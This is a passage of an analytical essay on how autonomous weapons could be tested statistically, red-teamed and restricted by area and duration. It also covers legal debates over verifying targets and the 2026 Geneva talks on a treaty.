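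The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. A hundred video frames of one man with a shovel are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Suppose the testers hire 30 role players and film each of them 100 times. If the correlation between errors on the same person is 0.1, the 3,000 encounters provide only as much information as about 275 independent ones. A test with no errors would then show an error rate below roughly 1 in 90. Hiring more people is much more useful than filming the same ones for longer.

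Those 3,000 encounters also cover only one set of conditions. Suppose the army expects to use the drone over five types of terrain, in four types of weather and from three viewing angles, and expects people to behave in six relevant ways, such as aiming, digging or raising their hands. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 360 combinations. Testing each one separately would take 1.08 million encounters. At five minutes per encounter and eight hours a day, a single test range would need about 31 years.

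DARPA faced the same problem in an earlier programme, Assured Autonomy. According to I-Connect007, studies indicated that assuring the safety of autonomous systems through physical testing alone could take millions of trials and perhaps decades.

### Getting by with fewer trials

The cheapest shortcut is to spread 3,000 encounters over all 360 combinations of conditions and report a single error rate. This average is valid if the mix of conditions in the test resembles the mix in war. But each combination gets only about eight encounters. If the drone attacked one in ten protected people who crawled through snow, eight such encounters would have a 43% chance of revealing no error. Taken alone, eight encounters without an error only rule out error rates above about 31%. An army that sent the drone to a snowy front full of wounded men would be relying on an average that hardly reflected those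 conditions.

Testers need fewer trials if snow worsens recognition by about the same factor over every terrain and for every behaviour, because they can then estimate its effect once instead of 90 times. Alternatively, they can choose combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as snow with crawling or forest with raised hands, occurs at least once. Thirty such combinations are enough, and testing each with 3,000 encounters would take 90,000 trials. Both methods can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. For example, the software might handle snow with crawling, and crawling seen from a low angle, but fail when a man crawls through snow and the camera is low.

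Simulation can generate a million encounters overnight, but it can measure a rare failure accurately only if the simulated scenes trigger the same errors as real ones would. I-Connect007 reports that simulation offers "very little confidence" about events that are unlikely but have grave consequences. Real trials can check a simulator only down to the error rates they can measure themselves. If the simulator predicts one error in 100,000 encounters, 3,000 real trials without an error are compatible with that prediction, but also with an error rate nearly 100 times as high. Simulation is more convincing as a way to find failures, because testers can reproduce a suspicious scene outdoors and see whether the drone gets it wrong.

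Testers could also spend most of the trials on difficult cases and then weight the results by how common those cases are. Suppose the drone attacks 5% of the wounded soldiers it meets and no other protected people. If the wounded are 2% of the protected people it meets, its overall false positive rate is 0.1%, which is the limit of 1 in 1,000. A general test of 3,000 encounters might include only 60 wounded soldiers, so it is more efficient to concentrate trials on them. The main weakness of this method is that the right weights change with the situation. Straight after an attack, the wounded might make up 30% of the protected people in view, and the same drone would then have a false positive rate of 1.5%.

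### Teams that play the enemy

Random trials reveal little about how a weapon will perform against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses, so testers also need a red team with orders to fool it. The marines who somersaulted past DARPA's detector fooled it without any knowledge of its software. An enemy who has captured a drone could do much better, so some of the red team should have access to the weapon and its code.

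The team should try to cause both kinds of error. Hiding a fighter tests for false negatives. Testing for false positives requires harmless people who look like targets, such as a child with a toy gun or a farmer carrying a pipe on his shoulder. Some team members should also act like frightened or confused civilians, since most people who trigger a false positive won't be trying to.

When a team tries to fool the drone, engineers can repair some of the failures it finds, and commanders can avoid the situations that cause the rest. But the results do not give an error rate. If the team fools the drone in 12 of 500 attempts, that 2.4% depends on the team's skill as much as the drone's, so it is a poor guide to how often the drone will be wrong over a village. If the team finds no failures, the drone may be robust, or the team may have lacked imagination or time.

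### ASIMOV: scoring the difficulty of a decision

A weapon that is right in 95% of easy scenarios may be worse than one that is right in 80% of very hard ones, so tests need to account for difficulty. DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) tries to do this. According to DARPA (2024), the programme does not build weapons but pays seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it.

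The contractors are building software that generates many variations of a scenario and makes them gradually harder. In a hypothetical example, a convoy first drives along an empty road, then past a school, and then past the school with children outside. Testers could record the point where a weapon starts making bad decisions. In its call for proposals, DARPA also asked for a way to systematically break ethical values down into parts that testers can measure. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the intended result to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale for how mature a technology is. The work has two phases and is supposed to last 24 months.

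"We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," said T. J. Klausutis, who manages the DARPA programme. Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the contractor RTX, told The New Republic that for a machine, doubt is more like probability, and that the necessary computation grows very quickly. A machine that considers five uncertain facts about a scene, each of which may be true or false, has 32 versions of the scene to evaluate. With 20 such facts, it has more than a million.

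A common difficulty scale would stop developers from getting impressive scores by choosing easy scenes. But somebody has to rate the difficulty, and the scenes that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for machines. ASIMOV also measures "military operational values", which include following the commander's intent. That is a reasonable requirement for a weapon, but a commander can intend something unlawful, so a good score would not remove the need for the lawyers' answer key.

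### Silent trials

An army can also test a weapon in a real war without letting it attack. It installs the weapon's recognition software on a reconnaissance drone, disconnected from any weapon, and records what the software would have attacked. Hospitals do something similar, called a silent trial, when they run a diagnostic system in the background without showing doctors its results. The drone's crew shouldn't see the software's suggestions either, because they might act on them.

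Such a trial exposes the software to real conditions that a training ground cannot reproduce, including the weather, the vehicles, the civilians and the base rate of fighters. It also lets analysts directly measure the share of proposed attacks that would have been wrong, with relatively little work. If the software watches 6,000 people in a month and would have attacked 60 of them, analysts need to investigate only those 60. If all 60 turn out to be lawful targets, the army can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such attacks would hit the wrong person. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 cases, all confirmed as lawful targets. To estimate how many fighters the software misses, analysts would have to investigate a random sample of the people it would not have attacked.

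The hard part is finding out who those 60 people were. On a training ground the testers can check the script, but in a war they may have only the video that the software analyzed. If they label a man a fighter because he has a rifle, they will count the software as correct even when it made the same mistake. Better evidence might come from troops who later reach the place, from prisoners or from intercepted messages, but only for some cases. The testers should count the rest as unknown. If they can resolve 40 of the 60 cases and all 40 people were lawful targets, then between none and 20 of the proposed attacks, or up to a third, would have been wrong.

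A silent trial also cannot show what happens after an attack, because the software never fires. Nobody surrenders to the drone or is left wounded by it, and the enemy has no reason to learn how to deceive it. The trial therefore provides good evidence about the first attack on an unsuspecting group, but much weaker evidence about a second attack.

### Testing again after every update

These results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. The Department of Defense requires further testing of any changes made after a weapon's first operational test, to check that they have not damaged critical safety features. Each new or altered operating state (a condition the system can be in) needs tests designed for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that this includes changes that result from machine learning. A weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, targets,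 surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The ICRC calls for a new legal review whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon's algorithms rapidly with new data. This is sensible, because every copy has the same flaw until it is repaired. But an army that updates its drones every week cannot hold 3,000 live trials each time. It would instead replay stored recordings through the new version and run simulations, and the directive recommends this sort of automated testing whenever feasible. Replaying recordings catches errors that the update introduced in familiar scenes, but the drone may also have become worse at something nobody recorded.

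Stored tests also become less useful with reuse. If engineers look at which recordings the drone got wrong and adjust the software until it gets them right, the recordings are no longer independent evidence, much like an exam whose questions the students have already seen. A separate team should therefore hold back some recordings and tell the developers only whether the drone passed or failed.

Even a secret test becomes less reliable if developers can take it repeatedly. A drone with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without an error. If the developers submit 20 versions with this same error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An official who sees only the successful result would have no reason to doubt it, so the approval file should list every attempt.

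### What only the war will reveal

Some of the conditions that determine the weapon's error rate arise only once the war begins. The army cannot know in advance what share of the people on a road will be fighters, or which civilian vehicles the enemy will take over. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies hack and deceive them and they may interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. A test team playing the enemy can imitate some of this, but the real enemy can keep learning after the test ends, for as long as the war lasts.

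People also behave differently when they might die. A role player who has heard the safety briefing raises his hands clearly and holds still, while a real soldier may drop his rifle, run and then fall over. Testers cannot wound people to study how the injured move, so they have to rely on actors and on footage from past wars, which may not include anyone surrendering to a drone.

A test also covers only the uses the testers had in mind. The directive requires American commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, but a unit that is losing may send an anti-vehicle drone against a crowd of people on foot because it has nothing else. The 3,000 clean encounters with parked cars would not show how the drone performs against that crowd.

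For these reasons, the first months of use are in effect a continuation of the test, in which failures can harm real people. The directive partly addresses this by requiring that a monitoring system be in place before fielding, to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Yet three of the ten offices in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment. A drone that loses its radio link and then destroys itself may leave no output to monitor.

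## Can limits on where and how a weapon is used replace judgment inside it?

A commander who doubts that a weapon can tell tanks from other vehicles can send it to a place where the only vehicles are tanks. Before launch, the commander decides that the weapon may attack everything that matches its target profile within a given area and period. People make most of the distinction between legitimate targets and everything else by finding out what is in that area, so the weapon only has to recognise a broad category. Navies use the Phalanx in roughly this way. Elsewhere, the method depends on how well people can control what the weapon encounters, and lawyers disagree about whether a decision made at launch can satisfy the law.

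### What each limit does

The ICRC wants a treaty to require several limits together. Restricting weapons to objects that are military by nature avoids most cases in which a target's status changes between launch and strike, but a civilian vehicle that resembles a tank can still match the weapon's target profile.

A small area and a short duration reduce the number of such vehicles the weapon will encounter. They also keep the commander's information current, since less can change in twenty minutes than in a day. A cap on the number of strikes stops one flaw from causing dozens of wrong attacks, though it doesn't make any single strike more accurate.

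The strictest limit would keep autonomous weapons out of any place where civilians or civilian objects are present. Even a desert may contain a well, a pipeline or a herder's hut, so an army that applied this limit literally could use the weapon in few places on land.

The ICRC also wants a person to be able to watch the weapon and stop it in time. Where that isn't feasible, the ICRC says the weapon must destroy or disable itself, though it doesn't accept this as a substitute for other precautions. If an army could reduce civilian harm by using a weapon that lets someone intervene, including a non-autonomous one, the law may require it to use that weapon instead.

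American policy already includes some of these limits. The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get further instructions.

### One weapon in two places

Suppose an army has a drone that searches for tanks and other armoured vehicles and carries enough munitions to attack everything it identifies as armoured. Its software mistakes 5% of excavators and bulldozers for armoured vehicles, because they are heavy, often run on tracks and have hot engines. The army first uses the drone over four square kilometres of desert, where scouts have found no civilian vehicles, and later over four square kilometres beside a town, where civilian crews are rebuilding a road.

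If the drone assesses each vehicle once, the number of construction vehicles it can expect to attack is:

f × (N + r × T)

Here f is the chance that the drone mistakes a construction vehicle for armour, N is the number of construction vehicles present at launch, r is the number that arrive each hour, and T is the number of hours it is active.

| Where and how long | Present at launch | Arriving per hour | Expected wrong attacks |
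|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, 30 minutes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Desert, 4 hours | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Beside the town, 30 minutes | 12 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Beside the town, 4 hours | 12 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Beside the town, 30 minutes, search area twice as long and wide | 48 | 12 | 2.7 |

With the same software, the drone makes 150 times as many mistakes on a 30-minute mission beside the town as on one in the desert, where it attacks a construction vehicle about once in 200 missions. Duration matters most in the desert, because any construction vehicle the drone meets there must have arrived after the scouts looked. Beside the town, the size of the area matters more, because doubling its length and width quadruples the number of vehicles already inside.

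A mistake by the army about where the tanks are also does less harm in the desert. If ten tanks are beside the town and the drone recognises 95% of them, about 7% of its attacks will hit construction vehicles. If the tanks left the night before, every attack will hit a construction vehicle. In the desert, a drone sent after tanks that have left will usually find nothing to attack.

Supervision would help beside the town, but much less than moving the drone to the desert. If an operator stopped 80% of wrong attacks whenever the radio link worked, and the link worked half the time, the expected number of wrong attacks on a 30-minute mission would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. Cutting the software's error rate from 5% to 0.1% would instead reduce the number from 0.75 to 0.015, which is still three times the number expected in the desert with the original software.

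The ICRC discusses a similar case, in which an army uses an autonomous weapon to attack troop carriers. If the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, launching it would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. Launching it without knowing what else could trigger it would also be indiscriminate. By this reasoning, using the drone beside the town is clearly unlawful, because it would attack at least one construction vehicle on about half of its 30-minute missions. The desert mission is probably lawful, though the ICRC does not say how unlikely a mistake must be.

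Even in the desert, the limits do not remove the need for judgment. The scouts had to decide what was there, and somebody must decide how long their report stays valid. The limits also do little to protect soldiers who surrender. After the drone's first strike, the crew of another tank may climb out with their hands up, and the drone will still detect a tank. A shorter mission or a cap of one strike makes it less likely that the drone attacks them, but does not help it recognise that they are surrendering.

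An enemy that learns of the limits can move its tanks next to the road crew. The law forbids using civilians as a shield, but the army would still have to hold the drone back or break its own rules. Limits therefore work best if an army has other ways to attack the targets that the drone isn't allowed to.

### The experience with mines

Governments have tried limits on use before, with landmines. They agreed on restrictions in 1980 and added requirements for fencing, monitoring and a limited active life in 1996. A large majority decided that these limits were not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned them in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful. The ICRC sees this precedent as a reason to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict the rest.

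The comparison with mines is imperfect because a mine can stay dangerous for decades after its users have left, while a drone with two hours of fuel has a built-in time limit. It is still useful because both weapons depend on soldiers following rules under pressure about where to use them and how to mark the area, and a retreating unit has little time to put up fences or send scouts.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets limits on the weapon's design. A munition falls outside the ban only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and attack a single object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. A reviewer can check these features before anyone uses the weapon, but it is much harder to check a promise to use it only in empty places.

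### When must someone verify the target?

The ICRC's limits follow from its view that people must make every legal assessment by the time they activate the weapon. The ICRC treats each strike as part of an attack that begins at activation, much as some rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

Sari argues that the duty to verify continues until someone or something has identified the actual target, because Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked" and not to a category. An army may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

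Case law gives this reading some support. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the Yugoslavia tribunal looked at who the victims of each incident were, and refused to decide whether attacks were lawful based on the character of the zones where they happened. By that reasoning, if the drone destroyed an excavator, a commander could not justify it by saying he had declared the area beside the town a combat zone.

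Sari divides verification into four elements:

1. **Information gathering** means finding out about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. **Reliability assessment** means judging how far to trust that information.
3. **Legal characterisation** means deciding whether the law allows an attack on such a target.
4. **Individuation** means confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one that the other findings concern.

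People and machines can share these tasks in different ways. Sari compares the Harpy with a hypothetical weapon, modelled on the SPICE-250 guided bomb, that searches an area for several types of target instead of being assigned a target.

| Element | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | People compile the signal library; the weapon detects radar emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches the area with its camera |
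| Reliability assessment | The weapon compares the emission with the library, to a level of certainty that people set | The weapon compares the image with learned features, to a level of certainty that people set |
| Legal characterisation | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which types of equipment are lawful targets |
| Individuation | The weapon confirms a particular radar and strikes at once | The weapon classifies each object, ranks the matches and tracks the chosen one until it strikes |

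In the second configuration, the machine does more of the verification. It relies on visual features that are only proxies for what makes an object a lawful target, and it must track the right object between choosing it and hitting it. The anti-armour drone works the same way. Its commander can decide that tanks are lawful targets, but the drone has to determine whether a particular vehicle is a tank or an excavator.

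Sari argues that if only people may make the legal assessments, and one of those assessments concerns an object that nobody has yet identified, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but neither the ICRC nor most governments do. To avoid it, the ICRC must accept that machines may perform part of the assessment. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that forbids this. Even the presumption of civilian status does not require a person to apply it, since a weapon that holds fire whenever its certainty is too low has the same effect.

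The ICRC has a partial answer, because limits can be so tight that nothing relevant changes between launch and strike. If scouts have watched every vehicle in a closed valley and know that all of them are enemy tanks, they have also verified whichever one the drone hits. But then the scouts have practically chosen the targets. Under a June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks, a weapon is not an autonomous weapon if people determine the "specific target or group of targets", so a drone used this strictly might not count as one. Over the desert, a vehicle could arrive after the scouts leave, so the drone has to do some of the verifying. Sari's account seems more accurate on this point.

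Nobody can assess the proportionality of a drone attack on a tank before knowing which tank the drone has found and what is next to it. Sari describes three responses. The drone could send its data to a person, which takes time and needs a communications link. It could make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. Or it could break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which protects them but often prevents the attack. The last option is a limit on use that the drone applies after launch, and it works only if the drone can recognise what it must avoid.

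Sari argues that if people could feasibly verify targets with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible normally requires an army to involve them. An army may leave the whole task to the machine only if the machine can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. For the drone beside the town, that would depend on how often it mistakes an excavator for a tank and whether an operator could check. The ICRC's proposed treaty would bar the drone from operating there, however good its software became.

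### What follows for weapons aimed at people

Nathan Wood, a Hamburg philosopher who defends some autonomous weapons, argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons and cannot support a ban on a whole class of them. A soldier who fires a rifle into a crowd acts unlawfully, but the rifle is still a lawful weapon. Likewise, using the anti-armour drone can be lawful in the desert and unlawful beside the town.

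The law makes an exception for weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ICRC counts a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if, in the circumstances where armies would normally use it, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. Wood and the ICRC therefore disagree partly about where armies would normally use autonomous weapons. A weapon may pass this test if it is normally used on an isolated trench line, but it may fail if armies will in practice send it into villages.

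The ICRC concludes that limits on use are not enough for weapons aimed at people. Even when an army can establish that an area has no civilians, it cannot rule out that a soldier there will surrender or be wounded in the next half hour. A person's status can change faster than any commander could foresee, so the ICRC wants a complete ban. It also has ethical reasons, which would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake. In December 2026, the Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* called on states to reconsider a specific ban on such weapons.

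Wood would allow such a weapon against uniformed soldiers if it could recognise those who were out of the fight, or if it were used in a way that made this unnecessary. Sari's argument doesn't support an automatic ban either, but if verification concerns the actual person under attack, it must include whether that person is surrendering or wounded at that moment. Detecting uniforms would not be enough, even where there are no civilians. There is little evidence that machines can recognise surrender and injury, so few current weapons aimed at people could meet this standard without a human check.

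Wood is probably right that distinction alone does not justify banning every anti-personnel autonomous weapon, but governments can ban weapons for other reasons. A careful army could use anti-personnel mines lawfully inside a guarded fence, and most states banned them anyway because limits on their use had failed to protect civilians. They might ban autonomous weapons too if they expect armies to ignore the limits. The ICRC argues that bans work best before armies field a weapon, as with blinding lasers. The reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut suggests there may be little time left to do that.

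### What governments have said

Some governments support a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the United States does not. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows an autonomous weapon to attack people if it passes the required reviews. The Associated Press (2026, via ABC News) reported that Russia, like other leading developers of AI weapons, wants more freedom to develop them.

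Ukraine officially prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the account of the Bakhmut test. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but allows people to provide it by setting the weapon's operating limits in advance. In its 2025 defence review, Britain announced plans for a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027.

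The phrase "context-appropriate" also appeared in drafts at the Geneva talks, where several delegations objected that it was too vague. Sari points out that it could either allow any division of labour that complies with the law or reserve certain tasks for people whatever the circumstances. Governments that disagree about the anti-armour drone could therefore all support the phrase.

### The Geneva talks

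Governments negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument". The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and other technology that can together find, choose and attack a target with deadly results without a human operator intervening. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition only a mixed success.

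Earlier drafts covered components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another computer may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles may change from attack to attack. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could contribute, and states might then have to give it a legal review. A network like the one Britain plans could raise this problem. Such a network also complicates limits on area and duration, because a commander would have to decide which parts of it they apply to.

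The convention's members met in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a legally binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

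The most detailed account of the final night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International. Supporters of a treaty began with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but gave up one part of it after another to win over Moscow and Washington. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer promised that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

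The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They did not settle whether it would be legally binding, and the final mandate does not commit them to any ban or limit on use. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding deal.

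Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in 1997, and the resulting treaty greatly reduced deaths and injuries from mines, although several major military powers never joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set strict limits for its members, but Russia and the United States could stay out.
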